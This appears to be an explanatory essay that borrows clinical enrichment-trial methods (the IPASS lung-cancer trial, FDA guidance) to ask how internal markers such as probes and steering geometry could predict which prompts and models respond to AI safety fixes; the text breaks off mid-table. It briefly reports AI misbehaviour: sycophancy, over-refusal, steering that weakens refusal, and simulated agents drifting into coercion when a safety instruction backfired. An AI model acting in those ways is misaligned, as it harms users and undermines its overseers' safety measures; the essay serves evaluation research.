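# Biomarker-enriched trials for AI safety fixes: predicting which models and prompts will respond

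## What enrichment trials are and how the idea carries over to AI models

An enrichment trial is a clinical trial whose organisers use a measurement taken before treatment to pick the patients in whom an effect should be easiest to detect. Cancer researchers rely on this method because a drug that blocks one faulty protein can only help people whose tumours depend on that protein. Developers of language models have a similar problem with fixes, which are changes intended to make a model safer, such as further training or a new system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text). A fix may help with some prompts or some models, do nothing for others and make a few worse. If developers could predict the outcome from measurements of a model's internal state, they could test each fix where it might help and apply it where it does.

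### The IPASS trial

Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009) reported the IPASS trial in *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*. The trial compared two initial treatments for advanced lung cancer in East Asia. It randomly assigned 609 patients to gefitinib, a pill that blocks the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), and 608 to standard chemotherapy. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The hazard ratio compares the rates of these events in the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours gefitinib.

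The hazard ratio for all patients together was 0.74, which suggests that gefitinib was moderately better than chemotherapy. But the survival curves crossed. Chemotherapy was ahead for the first six months and gefitinib after that, with medians of 5.7 months on gefitinib and 5.8 on chemotherapy. The curves crossed because gefitinib's effect depended on whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, so the overall ratio described neither group of patients. Among the 261 patients with a mutation, the hazard ratio was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.64). Among the 176 without one, it was 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98), meaning their disease progressed much faster on gefitinib than on chemotherapy. Tumours shrank in 71.2% of patients with a mutation on gefitinib and 47.3% on chemotherapy. In patients without a mutation, they shrank in 1.1% (one patient) on gefitinib and 23.5% on chemotherapy.

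IPASS selected patients by clinical traits rather than by mutation. It enrolled people with adenocarcinoma who had never smoked or had smoked lightly, because earlier work had linked those traits to a good response. Of the tumours tested, 59.7% carried a mutation, compared with 12.1% and 14.8% in two trials of unselected patients. But the other 40% of tested patients were in the group that did better on chemotherapy. A speaker quoted by CancerNetwork, an oncology news site, warned that selecting patients on clinical criteria alone could therefore harm those without the mutation. The AI equivalent of selecting patients by smoking history would be selecting prompts by topic or models by size.

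The investigators planned the mutation analysis in advance, but only as an exploratory objective, and they had usable mutation data for just 437 of the 1,217 patients. An early analysis of overall survival showed no clear difference between the treatments. Nearly 40% of the patients in each group later received the other kind of drug, which may have made a difference harder to detect.

### Prognostic and predictive markers

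An EGFR mutation is a predictive marker, which means it indicates how much a patient will gain from a particular treatment, whereas a prognostic marker indicates how the patient will fare with or without the treatment. People easily confuse the two, and the mistake is serious because a prognostic marker can look just like a guide to choosing treatment.

Suppose a developer measures something inside a model as it processes each dangerous prompt in a set, then sorts the prompts into "high" and "low" groups by the result. The developer then counts how often the model answers harmfully in each group, with and without a fix. The rates below are invented.

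| What the marker forecasts | Marker level | Failure rate without the fix | Failure rate with the fix | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only (prognostic) | High | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Risk only (prognostic) | Low | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Benefit only (predictive) | High | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Benefit only (predictive) | Low | 30% | 35% | −5 points |
| Both | High | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
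| Both | Low | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Someone who tested only the fixed model would misjudge both markers. With the purely prognostic marker, they would see failure rates of 30% and 10% and conclude that the fix works best on low-marker prompts, when it lowers the failure rate by ten percentage points in both groups. With the marker that forecasts both risk and benefit, they would see 10% in each group and discard the marker, even though only the high-marker group benefited. *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016), by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), illustrates both mistakes with survival curves and recommends comparing treatment with control both in patients who have the marker and in patients who lack it.

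The purely predictive rows follow the IPASS pattern. If half the prompts are high and half low, the fix lowers the overall failure rate from 30% to 20%. That respectable average hides worse results on half the prompts.

Whether a marker predicts benefit can depend on whether the drop in failures is measured in points or as a proportion. For the prognostic marker in the table, the fix removes a quarter of the failures in the high group and half of those in the low group, so the marker does predict benefit when the drop is measured as a proportion. An analyst therefore has to choose the scale before looking at the data. Points are the natural choice when every failure does about the same harm, because they measure how many failures the fix prevents.

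### The FDA's three kinds of enrichment

Selecting likely responders is only one way to enrich a trial. *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2019) is the standard account, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs. It defines enrichment as the use, planned in advance, of any patient characteristic to select a population in which a drug effect, if there is one, is easier to detect. It sorts enrichment strategies into three categories.

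Some enrichment strategies reduce noise. In the Veterans Administration blood-pressure trials of the 1960s and 1970s, investigators first gave prospective patients placebo tablets containing riboflavin, which makes urine fluoresce, and enrolled only those whose urine showed they were taking their pills. Other trials begin with a placebo period and drop the people who improve during it. A developer can similarly run each prompt several times before the trial and discard those whose results vary a lot between runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt chosen because it failed once will often pass the second time without any fix.

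Prognostic enrichment selects patients who are likely to have the bad outcome. A drug that halves mortality might cut it from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk one. The relative effect is the same, but it is far easier to detect in the high-risk group. An early trial of the heart drug enalapril showed a survival benefit with just 253 very ill patients, while later trials in healthier patients needed 2,000 to 4,000. AI developers already do something similar when they test a fix on prompts known to make models fail.

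Predictive enrichment, the third kind, selects patients who are likely to respond to the treatment. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab targets the protein HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. In patients with those tumours, the drug added roughly five months of survival. According to the FDA, the gain across all patients with metastatic breast cancer would have been under two months, perhaps too little to justify approving a drug that also damaged the heart. Routine AI safety testing has no equivalent of predictive enrichment, which is the only one of the three kinds that would need markers from inside the model.

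The FDA's main concern about all three is generalisation, including whether doctors can identify the same patients in ordinary practice and whether the drug might also help people the trial left out. In its guidance, the agency considers it desirable to have some data on patients without the marker, though not necessarily from the main trial. The case for such data is, if anything, stronger for AI fixes, because developers normally release a newly trained model to all users at once. A fix that looked excellent on high-marker prompts could still cause over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) on other prompts.

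### Reading and changing a model's internals

Training determines a language model's weights, a very large set of numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states, and they change with every prompt. We call one such list *h*.

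A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from *h*, such as whether the request is harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each number in *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a cutoff. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* without changing the model's weights, where *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets how strongly it is applied. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild *h* from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers try to work out what each feature represents, and can then monitor it or turn it up or down. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

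Probes and SAE features are therefore candidate markers, and a fixed rule that combines several of them into one score is a marker panel. Steering, fine-tuning, system prompts and filters are fixes. IPASS corresponds to this setup as follows.

| In medicine | In IPASS | In a trial of a safety fix |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A person with untreated advanced lung cancer | The unit: a prompt, a model or a training run |
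| Treatment | Gefitinib | The fix |
| Control | Chemotherapy | The same model without the fix, or with an older one |
| Marker | An EGFR mutation in the tumour | A measurement of activations made before the fix |
| Response | Tumour shrinkage, or slower progression | The drop in the unit's failure rate caused by the fix |

The first row is the loosest match. In a clinical trial the unit is clearly one patient, but in an AI trial it depends on the question. A thousand prompts run through one model count as a thousand units if the question is about prompts, but as only one if it is about models.

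### Model Medicine: the case for treating models as patients

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) makes the fullest argument for taking this correspondence seriously. It compares research on model internals to anatomy before clinical practice. Researchers can see structures in growing detail but have no systematic way to diagnose a model's condition or choose a treatment. Jeong proposes fifteen subdisciplines to fill this gap and sorts existing techniques by how invasive they are. Rewriting a prompt is like a lifestyle change, editing a few chosen weights is like a targeted drug, and full fine-tuning is like chemotherapy because it affects the whole system.

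Jeong responds to the objection that this is anthropomorphism by comparing the problems doctors and engineers face, without claiming that models are alive or conscious. Both have to maintain a complex system whose internal states they cannot observe directly, and medicine has the most developed methods for doing so. The paper still sometimes describes models in human terms, nicknaming one "The Neurotic Poet". *Machine Mirages* (2025), a taxonomy of AI failures, warns that without formal definitions, people map machine faults onto human disorders with no empirical basis. Its remedy is to define each fault mathematically, in terms of measurable outputs.

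The objection has little force against enrichment trials. A trial needs units, an intervention, a control, an outcome and a measurement made beforehand, and none of these has to involve humans. R. A. Fisher developed the theory of randomised experiments through work on plots of farmland. The objection is stronger against diagnostic labels borrowed from psychiatry, but a trial doesn't need them.

Jeong notes that models have an advantage over patients as trial subjects because they can be copied. In IPASS, researchers could not see how the same tumour would have fared on the other treatment, so they had to compare groups of patients. A developer can run the same prompt through a model with the fix and an otherwise identical copy without it, and so measure how that model responds to the fix on that prompt. This comparison still doesn't show how a different model would respond.

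Enrichment also requires units to respond differently, since no marker can help if every unit gains the same amount. Jeong's experiments suggest that they do, at least for instructions. In a simulated economy, agents using the small model Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time when told to act as citizens and 15% when told to act as merchants, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku barely changed between personas. The kind of task also matters. In the follow-up paper *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) gave competitive instructions to two copies of Claude Haiku in a repeated game of trust, and cooperation fell from about 95% to about 20%. Jeong rated the effect of such instructions in chess as negligible. These experiments were small, with ten matches per condition in the trust game, and the instructions were not safety fixes.

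The closest thing to a predictive marker in *Model Medicine* comes from Neural MRI, a tool that combines standard interpretability measurements into a "scan". Jeong took three small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions, then disabled or amplified internal components one at a time to see whether the model's predicted next word changed. Google's Gemma had no failures before tuning and 8 in 24 trials after it. Meta's Llama improved from 4 failures to 2, and Alibaba's Qwen stayed at 3. Jeong argues that tuning builds a fragile new circuit where the base model has none, reinforces a weak one and leaves a strong one alone, so that a scan of the base model can forecast the effect of tuning.

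That is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. All the trials used one prompt, "The capital of France is", and each of the three patterns appeared in only one model family. The rule comes from the same six models it explains, with no fourth family held back to test it. The three companies also tuned their models differently, so the models, which stand in for patients here, did not all receive the same treatment. Finally, the trials measured the stability of an answer about geography, which is not a direct measure of safety.

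Jeong calls the programme's treatment framework "entirely theoretical". *M-CARE* added twenty case reports, but only one rests on a controlled experiment, and no outside group has replicated any of them. The paper also, in effect, proposes a fault's origin as a predictive marker. Faults that originate in the instructions should respond to new instructions, while for faults that originate in the weights a new prompt is "palliative at best". A proper test would try both new instructions and changes to the weights on both kinds of fault. *MTI* (2026), the third paper in the series, profiles ten small models by behaviour alone and reports that their temperament scores are independent of model size. That is a modest reason to doubt that size, the easiest trait to look up, would make a good marker.

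### Two assumptions that medicine can usually make

The EGFR marker works partly because the subgroups are stable. A tumour that carries the mutation at diagnosis will usually still carry it when treatment begins, although Mok and colleagues acknowledge that mutation status may change as the disease progresses or during chemotherapy. Models change more abruptly, since a developer may retrain one within months. The prompts that fail, or the prompts that the fix helps, may then change too. If they do, a panel built on the old version will select the wrong prompts for the new one.

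The marker also has to mean the same thing in every patient. EGFR is the same gene in everyone, so IPASS could use one test kit, which looks for 29 known mutations, on every tumour. Activations have no such shared reference. A direction in *h* that signals a coming refusal in one model may signal nothing in a model trained separately, and *h* may not even have the same length in both. Jeong had a similar problem when scanning the three small models. Llama's activity was concentrated in the first two layers, while Gemma's was spread evenly across all of them, so each looked abnormal by the other's standard. Jeong abandoned the idea of a universal "normal" and recommended comparing a model with its own earlier state or with close relatives. A marker is therefore most likely to keep its meaning within a lineage, which is one pretraining run and every model derived from it. Experiments would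 have to establish how much further training a marker can survive even within a lineage.

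## Choosing the unit, the fix and the measure of response

A trial of a safety fix can use prompts, models or training runs as its units, and its results apply only to the kind of unit it used. Testing more prompts on one model, for example, does little to show whether a fix would help a different model.

### Prompts, models and training runs

Prompts are the easiest units to test, and a developer can run thousands of them. Because the model's weights stay the same, a direction in the activations means the same thing for every prompt. Prompts are therefore the natural place to start looking for markers, but the findings describe only one checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights.

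Models are the right unit for a company deciding which of its products should get a fix. But there are few of them, and many descend from the same pretraining run, so an analyst has to count related models in clusters rather than individually. A panel that compares models also needs measurements that mean the same thing in all of them, and activations don't readily provide these.

Training runs matter when the fix is a form of training. Fine-tuning involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples, so two runs from the same checkpoint on the same data can produce models that behave differently. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the randomness in generating answers averages out over many questions because it is independent from one question to the next. A training seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, instead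 affects the answers to all the questions together. Drawing more answers from one fine-tuned model therefore can't show how much of its improvement was luck.

How much this matters seems to depend on the test. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seeds and found significant differences more often than chance predicts on one benchmark and less often on another. A developer can check how much it matters for their own test by repeating the fine-tuning from copies of the same checkpoint. Fine-tuning once gives a sample of one training run, however many prompts the resulting model answers.

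### Defining the fix and scoring the answers

A fix needs to be defined as exactly as a drug and its dose. The definition should give the full wording and language of a system prompt, or the vector, layer and strength used for steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven formats of example prompt. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. All seven formats worked on average and none was clearly best, but a marker that predicts the response to one vector might not predict the response to another.

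Any further training may change a model's behaviour, so the fairest control for a fine-tuning fix is probably a copy of the checkpoint given the same amount of training on neutral examples, which would act as a placebo.

The developer also has to define failure. On dangerous prompts it usually means a harmful answer, and on harmless prompts it means a refusal. A trial should include both kinds of prompt, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

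Developers often use a second language model as a judge to score the answers, and the judge makes mistakes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models and sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Two judge models gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies they both scored. If a judge makes errors at the same rates with and without the fix, the measured response is smaller than the true one. For example, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would measure a true drop of 20 points as 17. The problem is worse if the fix changes the style of the answers. A model that learns to add warnings to its harmful answers might be scored as safer without becoming safer.

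Multiple-choice tests avoid both the sampling and the judge. Researchers can compare the two answers' logits, which are the scores the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The comparison is essentially exact, but it is further from actual behaviour. Lowering the failing answer's relative score by one unit cuts its probability from 50% to 27%, or from 1% to 0.4%. A fix could therefore have the same effect on every prompt in logits but very different effects in percentage points.

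### Testing the same unit with and without the fix

Most clinical trials, including IPASS, can't show how an individual patient responded to treatment. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, show that labelling patients as responders anyway can be misleading. They simulated a trial with 30 depressed patients and applied a standard rule that counts anyone whose symptom score falls by at least half as a responder. They then simulated how the treated patients might have fared on placebo. In one scenario, everyone gained the same amount from the drug, and the "responders" were people who would have improved without it. In another, the patients with the best outcomes gained the least from the drug.

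To tell these scenarios apart, researchers need a repeated crossover trial, in which each patient takes both the drug and the placebo more than once. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on personalised medicine in psychiatry and chronic pain, notes that such trials are rare because they tend to be very long and expensive. They also depend on each treatment wearing off completely before the next begins, which is implausible for psychotherapy.

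Language models remove most of these obstacles. A developer can repeat the same prompt as often as the budget allows, and no run affects the next. If the fix changes the weights, the developer can copy the checkpoint first and keep the original as the control. For each prompt, the estimated response is

*d* = (failure rate without the fix) − (failure rate with the fix).

Setting aside the judge's errors, the only uncertainty in this estimate comes from sampling.

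That uncertainty can be large. Larsen ran every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, when a model should always pick its top-ranked word, 5% to 12% did across the five runs. Larsen attributes this to tiny numerical differences in the computation and to errors by the judge.

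The instability also varied by topic. In an analysis that sorted the requests by keyword, 89% of those for copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. This matters for choosing prompts because a fix can't reduce failures on a prompt that never fails. Borderline prompts have more room to improve, but their responses are also the hardest to measure.

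### How noise limits even a perfect panel

Suppose a prompt fails 40% of the time without the fix and 20% of the time with it, and the developer draws 20 answers in each condition, or arm. The variance of a measured failure rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of answers. The variances of the two arms add up, so the noise variance of the estimated response is

(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.02.

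Its square root is about 0.14, so the developer is measuring a true 20-point drop with a standard error of 14 points.

Suppose the developer repeats this for many prompts with similar failure rates and finds that the measured responses have a variance of 0.04. Sampling noise accounts for 0.02 of it, so only half of the variance reflects real differences between prompts. Statisticians call this share the reliability of the measurement. Even a panel that forecast every prompt's true response perfectly could not forecast the noise, so its correlation with the measured responses would be the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. A developer who found a correlation of 0.6 might therefore underrate the panel, whose correlation with the true responses would be about 0.85.

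Drawing more answers raises this ceiling. The table keeps the real variance at 0.02 and changes only the number of answers.

| Answers per arm | Noise variance | Measured variance | Share that is real | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 320 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 94% | 0.97 |

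Real prompts differ in their failure rates, so an analyst would calculate the noise for each prompt and average it. A simple check is to run the whole comparison twice with fresh answers and correlate the two sets of responses, which estimates the reliability directly. This is in effect a repeated crossover trial.

Researchers can also reduce the noise without drawing more answers. Two identical copies of a model can get different scores through luck alone, so Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, make the two models being compared use the same random numbers when picking words. They prove that this lowers the variance of the difference in scores whenever the two models tend to succeed and fail together under the same random numbers. In their experiments, they reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

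Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect the method to help most with closely related models, such as fine-tuned versions of one model. A model with and without a fix is usually such a pair. In the worked example's best case, the fixed model fails only when the original also fails, and the noise variance drops from 0.02 to 0.008, as if the developer had drawn 50 answers per arm. The benefit is probably smaller for long answers, because the two texts soon diverge and the shared random numbers then apply to different sentences.

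### How noise creates false responders

Suppose a fix cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20% on each of 1,000 prompts. The developer draws 20 answers per prompt in each arm and counts a prompt as a responder if its measured drop is at least 30 points. About 300 prompts would pass by luck, and about 56 others would seem to get worse. The 300 "responders" would have an average measured drop of about 36 points. If the developer tested them again with fresh answers, their average would fall to 20 points, the same as everyone else's, and only about 90 would pass again. Only chance separates the 300 from the other prompts, so an analyst who searched the activations for a cause would have none to find.

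Cutoffs can mislead even when there is no noise. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a paper on Alzheimer's trials, describes how a clinically trivial benefit can push borderline patients over the cutoff for counting as responders. The same problem would arise if a prompt counted as "fixed" once a model's failure rate on it fell below 10%. A fix that took two percentage points off every prompt's failure rate would then seem to work only on prompts that started between 10% and 12%.

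Keeping the responses as numbers and adjusting them for noise is usually better. Medical researchers face the same problem in n-of-1 trials, which compare treatments repeatedly within one patient. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* recommends shrinkage, a weighted average of the patient's own result and the results of others. The more data there are on a patient, the more weight that patient's own result gets. In the worked example, the weight is the reliability of 0.5, so if the average drop is 20 points and one prompt shows a drop of 50, the adjusted estimate is 35.

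Developers also need to use one set of answers to choose prompts and another to measure how much the fix helps. If they pick prompts that failed unusually often and reuse those failures as the baseline, the improvement will look larger than it is, because some of those failures were due to chance.

### Whether response varies enough to predict

A marker is worth looking for only if the true responses differ, and in medicine they may differ less than people assume. If an antidepressant helped some patients a lot and others hardly at all, outcomes should be more spread out on the drug than on placebo. Munkholm and colleagues checked this in 222 trials with 61,144 patients. The ratio of the two spreads was 0.98 for final symptom scores and 1.00 for changes in scores, so they found no sign that response varied. This doesn't prove that everyone benefits equally, because a drug that helped the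 worst-off patients most could leave the spread unchanged. But *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published trials across medicine, also found that in most trials treatment barely changed the spread of outcomes or even reduced it. The difference that IPASS found between patients with and without an EGFR mutation may be unusual.

Wang provides a rough benchmark for language models, although it comes from tests of ability, not safety. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and split the variance of the differences into sampling noise and real variation between questions. If one model is the fixed version of the other, the real variation is the spread that a panel would have to predict. One comparison used two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software tasks. The standard error due to real variation was about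 a sixth of that due to sampling. At that ratio, a developer would need 36 answers per task in each arm to reach a reliability of 0.5.

Responses to steering vary much more. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours such as sycophancy and willingness to be corrected. They varied the steering strength and recorded how far the model's preference moved towards the intended answer. The effect varied widely between questions in every set, and in several sets the preference moved in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

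Braun and colleagues confirmed this on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023. They trained each vector on 250 examples and tested it on 500 others, comparing the logits for each question with and without steering. All seven prompt formats moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the model moved the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the format. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual sets of questions.

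This is good evidence that the effect of a fix can vary between prompts and even change sign. Braun and colleagues compared logits rather than sampled answers, so random sampling can't explain the reversals. But the percentages count every shift in the wrong direction, no matter how small, and many of those shifts may never change an answer. The experiment also covered only one model and one type of question.

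A second difficulty is that some of the variation in response has nothing to do with behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that steering worked better or worse depending on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". In some sets of questions this explained much of the variation, even though they had balanced the labels in the training examples. A panel could appear to predict response when it had only detected how the intended answer was labelled. Testing each question with the labels both ways round and averaging the results should remove that part of the problem.

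The large differences between sets of questions also mean that a developer could forecast part of the response from the topic alone, without access to the model's internals. An internal marker has to improve on that forecast. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) suggests some candidates by linking the geometry of a model's activations to how reliably steering works.

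### A safety instruction that reversed between languages

The effect of a fix can also reverse between groups of units, as it did in IPASS. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), whose title refers to harm caused by treatment, reports such a reversal between languages. Fukui simulated groups of ten agents, all run by Llama 3.3 70B, living in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the scenario escalated to sexual coercion and enforced silence. None, two, five, eight or all ten of the agents received a safety instruction of about 200 tokens, which told them to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui ran each of these five conditions 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese, for a total of 150 simulations.

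The outcome was an index of "collective pathology" that rose with the proportion of messages containing private asides or sexual content and fell with the proportion containing protective language. In English, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.24). In Japanese, it raised it by 0.77 (0.06 to 1.92). The unit in this experiment is a whole simulation, and the candidate marker is language. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that the instruction was safe to use everywhere.

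The Japanese result is much weaker than the English one, and its confidence interval nearly includes zero. Fukui had not predicted the reversal, and this first study was exploratory, although the abstract describes all four studies as preregistered. Fukui acknowledges a simpler explanation, that the agents in the Japanese simulations may have struggled because the instruction was always in English. The description of the scoring is also puzzling, because standardising scores within each combination of condition and language, as Fukui reports doing, would have made every group's average zero.

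The reversal also did not appear in two other models. Fukui repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, using ten simulations per condition. In Japanese, the index fell by 0.50 standard deviations for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for Qwen3-Next-80B, and neither change was statistically significant. In English, it fell for both models, but only the change for GPT-4o-mini was significant. So language may predict the direction of the effect for Llama, but there is no sign that it does for the other two.

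Fukui then extended the Llama experiment to 16 languages and 1,174 simulations, and reported that the instruction lowered the index in eight languages and raised it in the other eight. This split is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fukui sorted the languages by the direction of the effect in the first stage of the experiment, and with about 15 simulations per condition, noise alone could have put some languages in the wrong group. A later analysis found a clear improvement in the first group but no significant change in the second. This analysis also appears to have reused the first-stage simulations that defined the groups, which is the same mistake as picking responders from noisy data and then testing them on that data.

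The choice of outcome also mattered. When Fukui broke the index into its parts, the two groups of languages differed significantly only in how much the instruction increased private asides, which the software detected from brackets and asterisks. Changes in sexual content and protective language did not differ significantly. If Fukui had counted only harmful content, the split between languages might not have appeared.

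## Finding internal measurements that forecast response

Doctors can test for an EGFR mutation before treatment starts, so they can use the result to decide who enters a trial. A scan after a month of treatment might forecast survival better, but by then the patient has already had the drug. Similarly, a developer can take some measurements from the unmodified language model and others only once the fix is running. Only measurements from the unmodified model can be used to choose models and prompts for a trial. Those taken while the fix is running, like the scan, help the developer decide sooner whether to continue with it.

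A marker for enrichment also has to rank the trial's units, such as prompts. Most of the markers that researchers have found in unmodified models instead rank fixes, or the behaviours that a fix targets, so they help a developer decide what to try but not which prompts to try it on.

### Agreement among activation differences

Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others, and Braun and colleagues traced part of the difference to the data behind the steering vector. They paired each training question with an answer that shows the intended behaviour and with one that doesn't, recorded the activations for both, and subtracted one from the other. If *u*₁ is the difference for the first question, *u*₂ for the second and so on, the steering vector is their average:

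*s* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*.

The first candidate marker is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean, *s*. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel out and *s* describes none of them well. Two differences of equal length have an agreement of 1 if they point the same way and 0.71 if they are at right angles.

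Across the 36 sets of questions, higher agreement went with larger average effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way.

A second candidate measures how well the steering direction separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Each activation gets a position along that direction, and the discriminability index is

*d*′ = (distance between the two average positions) / (typical spread within each group).

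This index also predicted how well steering worked, and it suggests why. In his thesis, Braun found that for a behaviour that was hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the steering direction, but a different direction could separate them. So the model did represent the difference between the answers, but a simple average did not capture it.

Braun computed the markers from the training pairs alone and measured the effect of steering on other questions, which made the tests fair in one important way. But he tested only one model and did not set aside any behaviours to check the relationship between the markers and the effect.

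These markers also rank behaviours, not prompts. For many pairs of the seven training-prompt formats, the average effects on the 36 sets correlated above 0.8, so the same behaviours tended to respond whichever vector was used. The effects on individual questions agreed much less, and for some pairs they correlated negatively. A developer could use agreement to drop a behaviour that steering is unlikely to change, but would need something else to choose prompts within a behaviour.

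Agreement is also easy to raise without improving the fix. When Braun added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the training prompts, the differences agreed much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Agreement probably rose because every pair then contained the same contrast between instructions. A cutoff chosen for one prompt format would therefore be meaningless for another.

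### How crowded an SAE feature is

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested a marker that a developer can compute from the weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without running any prompts. Each SAE feature has a steering direction, which may have many close neighbours or be isolated. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, pushing one feature by α also pushes the other by about α*c*. Steering a feature with many close neighbours therefore pushes those neighbours too, and if they promote the same behaviour, a smaller push should be enough.

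To test this, Khan and colleagues steered with one feature at a time on 100 prompts about unsafe topics, at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20. For each feature, they recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They then calculated the rank correlation between this strength and the feature's crowding, measured as its average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. A rank correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 meaning no relationship, so a negative value here means that more crowded features tended to need less strength.

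The strongest correlation was −0.546, for 73 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the same layer of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it was −0.288. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were weaker, ranging from −0.16 to −0.27 across two layers and two measures of crowding. In Qwen3 8B, the geometry helped predict whether a feature would work at all, but not which of the working features would work better. The relationship also weakened in the deepest layers tested in the two Gemma models.

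Khan and colleagues also used geometry to separate easy features, which needed a strength of 3 or less, from hard ones. The AUC, the chance of ranking a random easy feature above a random hard one, ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. But geometry explained almost none of the variation in the strength needed on held-out features. This may be partly because the strength scale was coarse. In one condition, 87 of the 88 features that worked needed a strength of exactly 2, 3 or 5.

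The refusal detector was also crude. It looked for keywords and caught only 57.5% of refusals, which Khan and colleagues think made the correlations look weaker than they are. But every feature in the test had already passed a check that its direction changed the model's output. That check is itself an intervention, so the experiment doesn't show how well geometry would sort features that haven't been tested by intervention.

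Even a perfect version of this marker would only rank fixes by the dose they need. It would not predict which prompts will respond. A low dose could still be unsafe, because the neighbours that make a crowded feature easy to steer could also change other behaviours. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered runs

A developer who knew a fix's likely side effects could decide in advance which harmless prompts to include in the trial. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first measured the side effects directly by generating about 128,000 steered answers per model and having a judge model score each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a statistically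 significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points.

Developers sometimes try to anticipate side effects by checking the cosine similarity between two steering directions. This can't work in general, because cosine similarity is symmetric, while steering towards A often affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity to the refusal direction did not help predict the effect on refusals, so a steering vector that looks unrelated to refusal may still weaken it.

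Ong and colleagues built their own forecast from ordinary, unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. They trained a probe *r* for each behaviour at a later layer, and a linear map *W* that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering takes place. For a steering direction *v*, the forecast effect on a behaviour is

(*Wv*) · *r*.

*W* estimates what the push will look like when it reaches the later layer, and the probe estimates how much of it the model will express as that behaviour. Ong and colleagues then held out each steering direction in turn and compared its forecast side effects with the measured ones. The table gives the average rank correlations.

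| Method | What it requires | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of directions | The steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
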